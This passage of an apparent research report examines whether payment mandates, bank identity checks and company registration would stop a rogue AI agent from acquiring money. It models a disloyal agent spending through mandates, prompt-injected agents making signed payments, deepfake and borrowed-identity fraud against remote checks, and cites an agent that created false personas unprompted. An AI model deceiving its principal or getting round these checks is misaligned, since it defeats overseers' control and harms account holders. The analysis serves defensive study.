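|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Approved the mandate, according to a credential issuer or the agent's provider | Holds the key named in the mandate | Signed limits on goods, sellers and payment |
| Verifiable Intent | Holds a device key linked to a card | Holds the key named by the customer | Signed limits with a fixed lifetime |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Is a customer the shop can recognise | Has a verified origin and has come to shop | Mainly the payment token |
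| Mastercard Agent Pay | Has a Mastercard account | Is on Mastercard's register | A token, with Verifiable Intent to follow |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Has a payment method and confirmed the purchase | Works through a platform connected to the shop | A token limited by seller and amount |

All five systems rely on a bank or payment company to know who the customer is. The card networks' own systems are strongest at identifying the agent, while AP2 and Verifiable Intent are strongest at showing what the person has permitted. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026), who writes about payments and digital identity, argued that registration with a card network does not by itself give legally recognised proof of who an agent's principal is or what that principal has authorised. Birch added that if the principal is a shell company, even a perfectly signed credential identifies no real person.

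### What a valid signature leaves open

AP2 treats the agent itself as a potential attacker. It therefore keeps language models away from the approval screen and mandate verification, and requires the agent's provider to keep its own signing key out of the agent's reach. But a few of the rules are addressed to the shopping agent, and firms that want to rely on those rules have to enforce them by other means.

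Security researchers have concentrated on agents that have valid permission to spend but whose reasoning can be manipulated. *SoK* describes 12 kinds of attack that begin in one part of an agent's system and do their damage in another. One well-known starting point is prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the agent reads and follows as an instruction. A misled agent could make a payment that is correctly signed and within its limits. The signature proves that the agent's key approved the purchase, but not that the agent was serving its customer.

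Some of the 12 kinds have little direct evidence behind them, and the researchers marked those as more speculative. They also found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 in early 2026, so they assessed a design more than a system in use.

In the draft internet standard *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, Coetzee (2026) proposes short-lived tokens that each authorise one declared action, because an agent with standing authority keeps all of it after it is compromised. AP2's closed mandates are similar, since each covers only one basket. Its open mandates are riskier because the agent chooses the basket, but without them the customer would have to be available to approve the purchase when the tickets went on sale.

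Agents can also spend badly without any attacker. Visa (2026) tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, in which a model had to find out what a customer needed and buy nothing if no product fitted. The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. The benchmark was designed to measure competence, not disloyalty, but if honest agents often buy the wrong product, a strange purchase is weak evidence that an agent has turned against its principal.

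### How much agents were spending in late 2026

The card networks have published many figures about their partners but few about how much agents are buying. In December 2025 Visa reported "hundreds" of completed agent transactions in early pilots, according to Forrester's timeline. In March 2026 Mastercard and Santander announced what they called Europe's first live payment carried out by an AI agent from start to finish. The payment took place in a controlled setting, and Mastercard said it was not a commercial rollout.

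The card networks had moved beyond pilots by the summer of 2026. According to Birch, Visa announced live agent transactions across Europe in July, involving more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and Mastercard has since reported that all its European issuers can support Agent Pay. Mastercard (2026) also described live Agent Pay transactions around the world in its July results. These announcements give little indication of transaction volume, because an issuer that can support Agent Pay may not have processed any purchases by agents.

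In October, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said he expected agentic commerce to remain "very small" relative to Visa's whole business over the following year. Visa had processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents, according to Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). Agents could still make many purchases, since 100 million would be less than 0.04% of that total. Nearly 50 AI partners were live on Visa's network, and the company expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

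The best available estimate, from research that Mastercard cited in July 2026, is that agent-mediated purchases make up 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. The average one would therefore be worth about half as much as the average online purchase. "Agent-mediated" can include purchases that a person approved at the end, so the share that agents completed alone is probably smaller. McInerney said in September that consumers were using AI to shop but were not yet letting agents control payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

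The largest published count comes from China. Alipay announced in February 2026 that its AI payment service had reached 120 million transactions, mostly food and drink ordered through Alibaba's Qwen app. Alibaba's protocol supports both immediate payment and permission granted in advance, and the total does not show how many transactions used each.

Consumer products in the United States have had mixed results. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025 and decided to close it six months later. Walmart found shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside the chat as when they clicked through to its site. Meta's agent Muse has done better. Birch cited Meta's statements that 10 million Americans had downloaded it in 40 days, that shopping was its most common use so far and that the average purchase exceeded $200.

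### Does delegation wear the barrier down?

The argument that delegated payments weaken identity checks has three premises: more agents will hold spending power, their permissions will become broader and last longer because customers dislike repeating themselves, and customers will therefore rarely approve a purchase when it happens. If all three hold, an agent acting against its principal's wishes could spend the principal's money without anyone asking it to prove an identity.

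The first premise is probably right, even though volumes are small today. How much it matters depends on spending caps. The very large model described earlier would need 160 rented processors, which would cost about $234,000 a month in total. If each permission allowed $200 a month, the agent would need the full allowance from 1,170 permissions. A single shopping agent could not do this, but copies of one popular model might serve millions of customers. If they served 10 million, 1,170 would be about 0.01% of them.

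Raising the money this way would require many copies to misbehave together, and their mandates would have to allow them to buy computing power, which a mandate for concert tickets does not. Card networks and issuers would also have a good chance of noticing if hundreds of unrelated shoppers suddenly started paying the same cloud provider.

Business agents are a greater concern than shopping agents. A company's purchasing agent may have a large budget and a legitimate reason to rent servers, so the only limit on its spending is the one the company sets. Hobart-Williams reported that Visa expects business payments, particularly automatic payment of invoices, to be among the first uses of agents to be widely adopted commercially.

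The second premise is less certain. AP2 recommends short-lived permissions, and permissions under Verifiable Intent last at most 30 days. But the agent drafts its own mandate, and AP2's general framework makes the list of limits optional, so a hurried customer could approve a very broad mandate.

Revocation reduces the danger only if someone notices the problem. If an agent can spend r dollars a day from a total budget of B, and the customer revokes its permission after t days, the most it can misspend is:

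L = min(B, r × t)

If an agent's budget were large enough for it to misspend $50 a day, a customer who waited for a monthly statement would lose $1,500, about the price of one processor for a month. A customer who read an alert the same day would lose $50. Visa reported in July 2026 that 2 billion card credentials were enrolled in its two services for viewing and stopping recurring payments. The tools for revocation are therefore widespread, although enrolled cardholders may not be checking their payments.

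Expiry matters more when the owner has stopped monitoring the agent. Here the new systems are stricter than the informal arrangement they replace, in which an unattended agent with an ordinary card might go on spending until the card expires or the bank intervenes. Under Verifiable Intent, the agent's permission would lapse within 30 days, and renewing it would require a signature from the customer's device.

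Evidence for the third premise is mixed. Version 0.2 of AP2 exists largely to let agents buy things while the customer is absent, but in a Mastercard report only one in ten people were willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. Walmart's experience suggests that a shop need not lose sales by sending customers to its own checkout. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* describes another option, in which shops ask for fresh approval when a purchase looks doubtful. As agents get better at shopping, customers will have less reason to check what they buy. Approval will probably become rare for groceries and software subscriptions well before it does for large or unusual purchases.

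Even if the premises are only partly true, the conclusion is correct that the identity check itself cannot stop an agent from misusing its owner's account. Traceability and liability remain, but both work mainly after the money is gone.

The signed records lead investigators to the principal, who in this case is the victim, and often to the company that provides the agent. That company can shut the agent down and check other copies for the same fault, and the victim can sue the company.

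Issuers often have to refund unauthorised payments, which gives them a reason to catch misuse early. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a use counts as unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and a signed mandate is strong evidence of authority. If an agent exceeds its mandate, the records show that someone failed to enforce the limits. If it misuses money within the mandate, the issuer may be able to use the same records to refuse a refund, and would then have less reason to look for disloyal agents.

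### An identity check passed in advance

These systems still require a person to pass an identity check, but the person does so once, often years before authorizing an agent to spend on their behalf. After that, the person's permission limits how much the agent can spend, for what purpose and for how long.

An agent without a principal gains very little from these systems because it has no card account and nobody to approve a mandate. According to Birch, Mastercard's position is that only registered agents can transact. To spend money, an agent without a principal would have to trick someone into granting a permission, get an account under a false identity, or find a substitute such as a company account or a stablecoin payment.

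The new limits also apply only where firms have adopted them. Under the specification for the Universal Commerce Protocol, Google's broader standard for agent shopping, AP2 mandates are an optional extension that takes effect only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. Elsewhere, an agent with its owner's card number can often pay as the owner would, without signed limits or a 30-day expiry.

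## Forged and borrowed identities

An agent without a principal could still try to open an account under a false identity. Human criminals do this regularly, and their record is the best available evidence of how often remote checks misidentify applicants.

### Four kinds of false applicant

A forged document, which is either a complete fake or a genuine document that someone has altered, defeats the step in which the bank validates the evidence. A synthetic face or voice (a deepfake) defeats the liveness check or the face comparison. An invented person defeats the search for matching records, because some of the details belong to a real person. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, calls this a "synthetic identity" and defines it as a combination of real and fake personal information. Finally, an identity can be entirely real but lent or sold by its owner, or stolen. The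 records are then correct, and if the owner takes part, the face matches too.

Fraudsters often combine forged and borrowed identities. One country's authorities described "hybrid" identities that merge details of victims and suspects, according to the Financial Action Task Force's December 2025 study *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*.

| False applicant | Step it defeats | What may still catch it |
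|---|---|---|
| Forged document | Validation of the evidence | A second look at the file, or a query to the issuing authority |
| Synthetic face or voice | Liveness check, face comparison | A fresh live check, or a search for the same face in other files |
| Invented person | Match against records | Links between accounts that share details |
| Stolen identity | Match against records, and validation if the document is genuine | A complaint from the real owner |
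| Lent or sold identity | Every step, if the owner takes part | Transaction monitoring, or the owner's change of mind |

An invented identity can go undetected for a long time because no real person gets an unexpected bill and complains to the bank. Someone who has sold their identity may also not report how it is used, even if they notice.

### Independent trials of remote checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most detailed public trials of remote identity proofing, at a test facility in Maryland. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the earlier round, in which DHS tested 12 document-checking systems on 1,000 real identity cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS never released the detailed results, but it recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. The US standards agency NIST adopted that recommendation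 in its digital identity guidelines.

DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 as the Remote Identity Validation Rally. For each measure, it set a minimum threshold for an effective system and a stricter goal. The table shows how many systems kept attackers' success within the threshold or, for impostors who demographically resembled their targets, within what DHS considered acceptable.

| Check tested in 2025 | Systems | Kept attacks within the limit |
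|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 7 | 2 |
| Face comparison, demographically similar impostors | 16 | 7 |
| Active liveness (the applicant has to do something) | 6 | 3 |
| Passive liveness (software only analyses the image) | 12 | 1 |

Document checks were the weakest point. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a system that refused only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another refused more than 97% of genuine cards and accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a fake was more likely to pass than a genuine card. The best systems did far better. Microblink, a vendor that took part in the DHS tests, reports its own results in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, where it accepted 0.88% of fakes and refused 3.15% of genuine documents.

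Face comparison is a more mature technology. DHS tested it with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems met every threshold. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that impostors who shared their target's demographic group produced 11 times as many false matches on the median system. Even so, the vendor Shufti said its system made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. At that rate, an impostor relying on a chance resemblance would almost always fail.

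Liveness results varied more. The earlier round involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. The median system accepted 2% of attacks that used screens or printouts, and the worst accepted 88%. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that in 2025 one active system stopped every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users. The best passive system let through 1.7% of attacks, and an active system from Idemia let through 3.3%.

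DHS tested the steps separately, so the chance of passing all of them has to be estimated. Suppose a bank used the document system that accepted 13.8% of fakes together with Idemia's liveness check, and the face comparison let every attack through. If errors at the two steps were independent, an attack's chance of success would be 0.138 × 0.033, or about 0.46%. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeded would be 37%. With Microblink's document check and the best passive liveness system, that chance would be about 1.5%, so the bank's choice of supplier would change the risk roughly 25-fold.

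These calculations probably overstate how well the systems stop fraud. A 3.3% error rate is an average over the attacks the testers chose, so a system could stop every kind of attack in the trial except one, and a fraudster who found that one could use it every time. The liveness trials tested "presentation attacks", in which the attacker shows something to a camera, but not attacks that replace the camera's video with a prepared recording.

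Independent tests of deepfake detection in identity checks seem scarcer than vendors' claims about it. Biometric Update reported that spoofed documents remained hard to detect in a competition at a 2025 academic biometrics conference, which covered fake identity cards rather than faces.

### False accounts that banks really opened

Criminals do succeed in practice, which trials cannot show because they measure error rates under known conditions. FinCEN's analysis of banks' reports shows that criminals have opened accounts with identities that the banks suspected were AI-generated, and used them to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. FinCEN gave no success rate and no total. Banks often discovered the false documents when they rechecked the papers from account opening or investigated accounts that already showed suspicious activity.

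In the clearest single case, prosecutors told an Amsterdam court that a man had opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names by combining their identity documents with manipulated images of his own face. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that the bank noticed when an application paired a woman's identity card with a picture of a man. The defendant denied knowing about the deepfakes. In June the court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report on the verdict, puts the number of accounts at 47 and says the applications went on for months.

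ABN AMRO failed dozens of times to notice that the same applicant had returned under a new name, and a careless mistake exposed him. Nobody has published how many of his applications failed, so his success rate is unknown. The case also concerns only one bank, and a bank can change its software within weeks of discovering such a flaw.

Monitoring after an account is opened may not catch a false identity that the first check missed. The Dutch central bank, DNB, expects banks to examine higher-risk customers more closely, so a customer with a false identity who looks ordinary may receive little attention. An evaluator who expects monitoring to make up for a weak first check needs evidence that the monitoring works.

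### Borrowed identities at work

For several years North Korea has placed remote IT workers in US companies under American identities. These schemes deceived employers rather than banks, but they are directly relevant to agents because an agent could plausibly do remote software work for money.

One group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. That comes to about $62,500 per identity over several years. Separately, a Ukrainian man sold stolen identities to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 U.S. companies. He was sentenced to 60 months in prison and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, according to the department's *Ukrainian National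 Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

The workers also needed people in the United States. Christina Chapman received laptops from employers, kept them running in her home, filled in identity forms and made it appear that the workers were in the country. She charged $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), and a court ordered her to pay the same amount. She and other hosts have gone to prison. Two men received 18 months each for hosting laptops, and the U.S. Department of Justice counted them as the seventh and eighth such hosts sentenced in five months.

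Employers' identity checks evidently did little to stop these schemes, which lasted for years and reached many companies. But the workers were real people who could do the job and speak to a manager, and they had a government's support. The scale of the fraud is therefore better evidence of how easily people can get hired under false identities than of what an agent could do alone.

### Why vendors' fraud counts are weak evidence

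Companies that sell identity checks publish much larger numbers. Entrust's deepfake detections rose 165% in a year, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026). Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts fraud at 22.49% of cryptocurrency verifications in the first half of the year. ABA Banking Journal's *Deepfake detection efforts foiling fraudsters* (2026) reports a LexisNexis estimate that 85% of identity fraud cases use generative AI.

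A detection is an attack that failed, at least at that step. The number of detections equals the number of attacks multiplied by the share that the software catches:

detections = attacks × detection rate

If the number of attacks stayed the same and a vendor improved its detection rate from 30% to 80%, its detections would rise by 167%. Customers would be safer, but the reported increase would be nearly the same as Entrust's. The published increase alone cannot show whether detection improved or attacks surged. For agents, the number that matters is how many attacks got through, and a vendor cannot count fakes it failed to recognise.

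Repeated attempts also distort percentages. Suppose that 95 honest people each apply once and five fraudsters each apply six times. Fraud accounts for 30 of the 125 verifications, or 24%, although only 5% of the applicants are fraudsters. Shufti's customers are also not a random sample of businesses. Cryptocurrency exchanges attract launderers, and a firm that already has a fraud problem has more reason to buy fraud detection.

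Some of the fraud that vendors report may be honest customers who were wrongly refused. If a million people applied, 1,000 of them with forged documents, a checking system with Microblink's error rates would refuse about 991 forgeries and 31,500 genuine documents. If the vendor counted every refusal as an attack, only about 3% of the attacks it counted would be real. Vendors presumably review doubtful cases before counting them, but they rarely publish how.

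Alarming figures also help these companies sell their products, and favourable results get more publicity than bad ones. DHS anonymised the systems in its trials, and successful vendors then identified themselves, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* describes. The company whose document checker refused 97% of genuine cards has had no such reason to identify itself. An evaluator who relied on vendors' announcements would see mostly the best results.

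The counts are still of some use, because a shift from one country's driving licences to another's, or a sudden rise at many vendors at once, may be an early sign that criminals have changed their methods. FinCEN also saw more reports of suspected deepfakes from 2023 onwards, which matches the general trend in the vendors' counts. But these are also reports of suspicion, and banks may have filed more of them partly because they had learned what to look for.

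### How banks can strengthen remote checks

A bank choosing a liveness system will usually ask whether an accredited laboratory has tested it. The best-known is iBeta, which follows the international standard ISO 30107. Paravision, a vendor, points out that the standard sets neither levels of attack nor a pass mark, so iBeta has defined its own. A certificate therefore means that the system resisted a particular set of attacks. Paravision considers certification a useful baseline and recommends the DHS results for comparing products. Paravision benefits from this advice because it had the best passive system in that trial, but its reasoning is sound, since a pass does not distinguish a system that barely qualified from one that stopped every attack.

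Document testing has begun to catch up. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025) sets common definitions for the share of fraudulent documents a system accepts and the share of genuine ones it rejects. A bank needs both figures because a system could avoid accepting any fraudulent documents by rejecting every document.

Certified systems still face attackers who replace the camera's video feed instead of showing the camera something false. FinCEN notes that some products can flag signs of a replaced feed, and that a customer who keeps reporting technical problems during a live check deserves a closer look. Authorities that contributed to FATF's study encourage banks to use checks built into the device's hardware and to combine active and passive liveness checks. Detection techniques can also quickly become obsolete, according to the study. Test results from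 one year are therefore a poor guide to how a check will perform three years later.

Better image generation does not help an applicant get past checks against registers and credit files. A wholly made-up name will not appear in a population register, but a stolen identity will, so this check offers little protection against identity theft. Comparing new applicants' faces with those already on file would address repeated use of one face, the weakness in the Dutch case, but would miss a fraudster who presented a different face every time.

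LexisNexis, a vendor, reports that criminals complain on forums about real-time liveness checks, device recognition and the analysis of phone numbers and email addresses. These complaints don't establish how often fraudsters give up, but they suggest that the controls around the identity check matter as much as the face comparison. Many of these controls would also apply to an AI agent, since it must also connect from a device and use a phone number and email address.

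A bank can avoid having to judge whether images are genuine by reading a document's chip or a digitally signed credential, or by asking the applicant to come to a branch. Branch visits are expensive and exclude customers who live far away, and a good forgery or a willing accomplice can still fool staff. But a visit would be a much harder obstacle for an agent than for a human fraudster, who can walk in. A bank could require visits only from applicants whose remote check left doubts, or from customers asking for larger limits.

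### What an agent would lack and what it could buy

Fraud rings have accomplices, capital and patience. Agents have plenty of patience, since software can fill in forms at any hour, in many languages, for as long as someone or something pays to run it. Much of the skill involved is also now built into software, which an agent can use as easily as a person can. FinCEN found that generative AI had lowered the cost and time needed to attack identity checks, and Europol, the EU's police agency, told FATF that off-the-shelf tools now let unskilled offenders carry out sophisticated frauds. The agent in AISI's July incident created and managed several false personas unprompted, although it never dealt with a bank.

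When an application is entirely remote, the bank receives only data, images and video. The checking software processes them the same way whether a person or an agent sent them, so the evidence from human fraud applies fairly well to this step. An agent's one disadvantage is that it has no face of its own, so it has to rely entirely on synthetic or stolen images, whereas the Dutch fraudster worked from pictures of himself.

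Physical tasks are harder. According to iProov (2026), which sells liveness checks, border police who stopped the Dutch suspect found debit cards and PINs for several accounts in his car, and cameras had recorded him depositing cash. The North Korean workers needed someone to receive their laptops. An agent would have to hire people for such work, though it might need less help than a criminal does, because it has no stolen cash to deposit and can pay for rented computers online without handling a card. It would need no physical help to open an account that works as soon as the application is approved, but it would need an accomplice if the bank required a card to be activated from a home address.

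An agent might not be able to afford accomplices. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials started with $300 each, far less than Chapman's $176,850. That comparison overstates the difficulty, because Chapman served many workers and an accomplice might accept a share of future earnings. Fraud could also supply some of the money, since the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) lists loans among the things criminals can obtain with synthetic identities. An agent with enough cryptocurrency to pay a first accomplice would not need a bank account to start.

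An accomplice's trust is harder to buy. Only the accomplice risks prison, and each new conviction gives the next candidate a reason to refuse or ask for more money. A human ring can promise to look after its members or threaten those who talk. An agent could do the same, but people may doubt its promises and threats.

An agent would also use its account differently from money launderers, who often need one for only a short time. FinCEN tells banks to look for rapid transactions in new accounts and for withdrawals immediately after deposits. An agent that received modest payments and paid a monthly server bill would show neither sign. But it would have to keep the account for months, during which the identity's real owner might complain or a review of old files might expose the forgery. Human cases rarely show how often false accounts last that long, because mostly the detected ones become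 public.

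## Companies and cryptocurrency wallets as substitutes for a personal identity

An AI agent that uses a company or a cryptocurrency wallet might not have to pose as a human with a forged or borrowed identity. A company is a legal person though not a human being, and software can run much of its business. Whoever has a wallet's key controls the money in it, without an identity check. In 2026 several firms promoted companies, wallets or both as a way for agents to do business on their own behalf.

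### Why a company's identity leads back to a person

Registering a company usually requires only filing a short document and paying a fee. The usual form for a small American business is the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. Many states register an LLC without asking for its members' names.

A person has only one legal identity but can found as many companies as they can pay for. A bank that looked only at registration papers could not tell that the same customer had come back under a new company name. US banks therefore must identify every individual who owns 25% or more of a company, and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling it. If five partners own 20% each, none reaches the ownership threshold, but the company still has to name a human who is in control.

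In the 2010s Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued that software could control a company with no human members. Under his proposal, a founder would form an LLC, sign an operating agreement committing it to do whatever the software decided, and then withdraw, leaving it without members. The LLC would be a legal person even though the software was not. Critics replied that legislators never intended this and that courts would probably find a way to prevent it. Many LLC statutes also dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period.

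John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, made a related argument in a 2023 essay in *Science*. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, summarise it as the claim that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. The argument relies on the statutes not addressing the question, so a court could still rule either way.

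Even if the scholars are right that a company with no humans could exist, it would have nobody to name on the bank's form. Federal law requires banks to identify a company's owners and controllers, and state company law cannot waive that requirement. The company could keep an account that a human founder had opened before leaving, but only until the bank asked the founder for something.

### Meow: five minutes of human time

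Meow, a San Francisco financial technology company, has come closest to making the agent-run company an ordinary product. It launched banking for AI agents in April 2026. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* describes an agent that can form a company, obtain a tax number, complete the know-your-customer checks and open an account, all from one typed instruction. In May, Meow's chief executive wrote in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) that each agent could run its own LLC, with its own account and card.

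*Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026), Meow's own instructions, says every authorised signer needs a government photo ID. If another company owns the applicant, Meow traces the chain of ownership up to natural persons. The agent signs up with a business email address, reads the confirmation code from the inbox and submits the company's details. It then sends the human owner a link to Plaid, a company that checks identities. The owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Arvanaghi calls this "the one step that requires a human" and estimates that it takes about five minutes.

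Once the check clears, Meow gives the agent a key that lets it read the account and prepare payments, which the owner must approve. The limit is built into the key, so the agent can't exceed it even if someone persuades it to try. But owners can choose a setting that lets the agent pay without approval. A person could therefore spend five minutes proving their identity, turn on this setting and never look at the account again.

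An agent can't use Meow's service without a person behind it, but a willing owner now has very little work to do. Even if every account needed its own five-minute check, one person could complete 100 of them in a little over eight hours. An agent that hired account holders might therefore need only one or two, however many companies it ran. The banks behind Meow can see the same owner's name on every application and could set a limit, so in practice the number of accounts depends on how many companies a bank will accept from one owner.

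### Manfred: a company without a named human

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a small project that builds financial tools for agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company. According to JBizNews, ClawBank said that nobody had directly instructed the agent to do this, and cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC. BlockEden.xyz, a firm that sells services to cryptocurrency projects, wrote in its blog post *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) that the agent also obtained an employer identification number (EIN), opened a federally insured deposit account and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. An EIN is the tax number a US company needs for most banking.

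ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had autonomously formed its own corporation before (da Costa, 2026, *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*). That may well be true of the paperwork, but the form for an EIN must name a "responsible party". The US tax authority, the IRS, requires this to be an individual with their own taxpayer number, except for government bodies. BlockEden.xyz told its readers that no human had signed the founding documents, but then acknowledged this requirement. It said that either ClawBank named Conder or another human on the form, or the form contained statements that the IRS would consider inaccurate.

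None of these three accounts identifies the responsible party, and ClawBank does not appear to have published the form. No one has explained whose identity document the bank accepted, either. The simplest explanation, though it is an inference, is that both applications included a person's details, since the IRS issued the number within seconds and asks online applicants for the responsible party's taxpayer number.

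The order of events is also unclear. According to JBizNews, Manfred said in a manifesto that it had a bank account before it registered the Ohio company. If so, the account was not opened in the company's name and must have belonged to someone else.

Manfred is therefore decent evidence that an agent can fill in official forms correctly when someone's details are available to it, but very weak evidence that it can do without them. The responsible-party line on the tax form and the bank's file on the individual it verified would settle whether Manfred relied on a person's details. Until someone produces those records, evaluators should not count Manfred as a case of an agent getting past a legal identity check. BlockEden.xyz expected that there might be a thousand agent-formed companies within a year. Given services like Meow's, that could easily happen even if every one of those companies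 had a human owner.

### Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, may create a legal form for companies run by agents. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's annual report (2025) described plans to test agents in corporate governance through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that exempts participants from certain rules for a limited time. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent manages without routine human supervision.

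The agent would manage the company, which would be a legal person owned by a single member, without becoming a legal person itself.

#### Who would stand behind the company

The draft defines the member as an individual or one of several kinds of Delaware organisation, such as a corporation or an LLC. But only organisations can apply to join the sandbox, and the applicant has to become the member. During the trial, every AIC would therefore belong to another organisation, and any human owner would own it only indirectly.

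An applicant must still name an individual as its point of contact with the state. The company's registered agent, a firm that receives legal papers on its behalf, must hold contact details for a "member representative", who must also be an individual. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set rules on how registered agents verify the people in their records. It contains no general duty to name the humans who ultimately own the member, although the state can ask applicants for more information.

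One AIC could not own another, so agents could not build a chain of companies that belonged only to each other. An AIC that lost its member would be dissolved by law, which rules out Bayern's scenario. If it lost its agent instead, the member would have to run the business until it appointed a replacement, which it would have to do within 30 days.

#### Capital and liability

The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of capital, K. To count as adequately capitalised, an AIC would have to be able to pay its debts as they fall due and also meet two numerical conditions:

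assets > liabilities + K

cash ≥ K

If K were $100,000 and the company owed $50,000, it would need more than $150,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or securities it could sell quickly.

The member would not normally have to pay the company's debts. It would lose this protection if it used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. If the company was not adequately capitalised when the harm occurred, the member would also lose its protection against claims that the company was merely the member's instrument.

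Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the liability shield seemed excessive and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). But another clause of the draft seems to weaken that protection, because it requires the member to pay in more money whenever this is necessary to keep the company adequately capitalised. The company's creditors can enforce that duty. If an agent ran up a $1 million liability, the member would have to cover most of it under a literal reading. The legislature or a court would have to reconcile the two clauses, and the outcome matters because a member who could lose a lot of money has a stronger reason to watch the agent.

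#### Supervision

A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, would decide which companies to admit. Each applicant would have to swear that it is technically able to shut its agent down. The agent would have to document every action in a signed record, which the state could inspect on request. Quinn (2026) pointed out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the draft exempts many of these records from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public mostly could not see them.

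An AIC in the sandbox could deal only with organisations, and would have to tell them that it is part of a temporary test, when the test ends and how to complain. These organisations would presumably include banks and cloud providers, which would then know from the start that an agent was running their new customer. They could not learn this from an ordinary LLC's papers.

The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company could run its test for at most 24 months. The law would expire three years after enactment.

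#### What the exclusion of banking means

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, the second of whom is Delaware's Secretary of State, wrote that "Banking is excluded." The draft bars AICs from "the business of banking" as defined in an existing section of Delaware law. That section, reproduced in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 126. Banking power denied* (2026), denies corporations the power to take deposits or to issue notes that circulate as money. An AIC could still have a bank account, and the capital rules allow for this by counting a balance in a deposit account as cash.

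The committee could exempt a participant from Delaware's rules if the agency responsible for them agreed, but not a bank from the federal duty to identify its customers' owners. When an AIC applied for an account, the bank would therefore identify the company's member and then the individuals who owned or controlled that member.

The AIC would add very little for an agent trying to acquire resources by itself. An owner can already put an agent in charge of an ordinary LLC, with fewer disclosures and no committee. The AIC would mainly give owners legal certainty and protection from liability. It could weaken the identity barrier indirectly if banks got used to customers run by software and stopped treating the absence of an active human as suspicious.

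#### The congressional inquiry

Supporters told Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, that the sandbox would let the state test how autonomous businesses operate. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argued that such businesses will exist anyway and that, unless they have somewhere to operate lawfully, they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Delaware also has a financial interest, because corporate taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax.

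On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. According to TechSpot, the governor's office said it was reviewing the letter, and the bill was likely to be introduced in 2027. On 19 November Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly.

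The bill would need approval from three-fifths of each chamber because it imposes a tax. If it became law in June 2027, the sandbox would open by December of that year and close by mid-2030.

### Laws on AI personhood and company ownership

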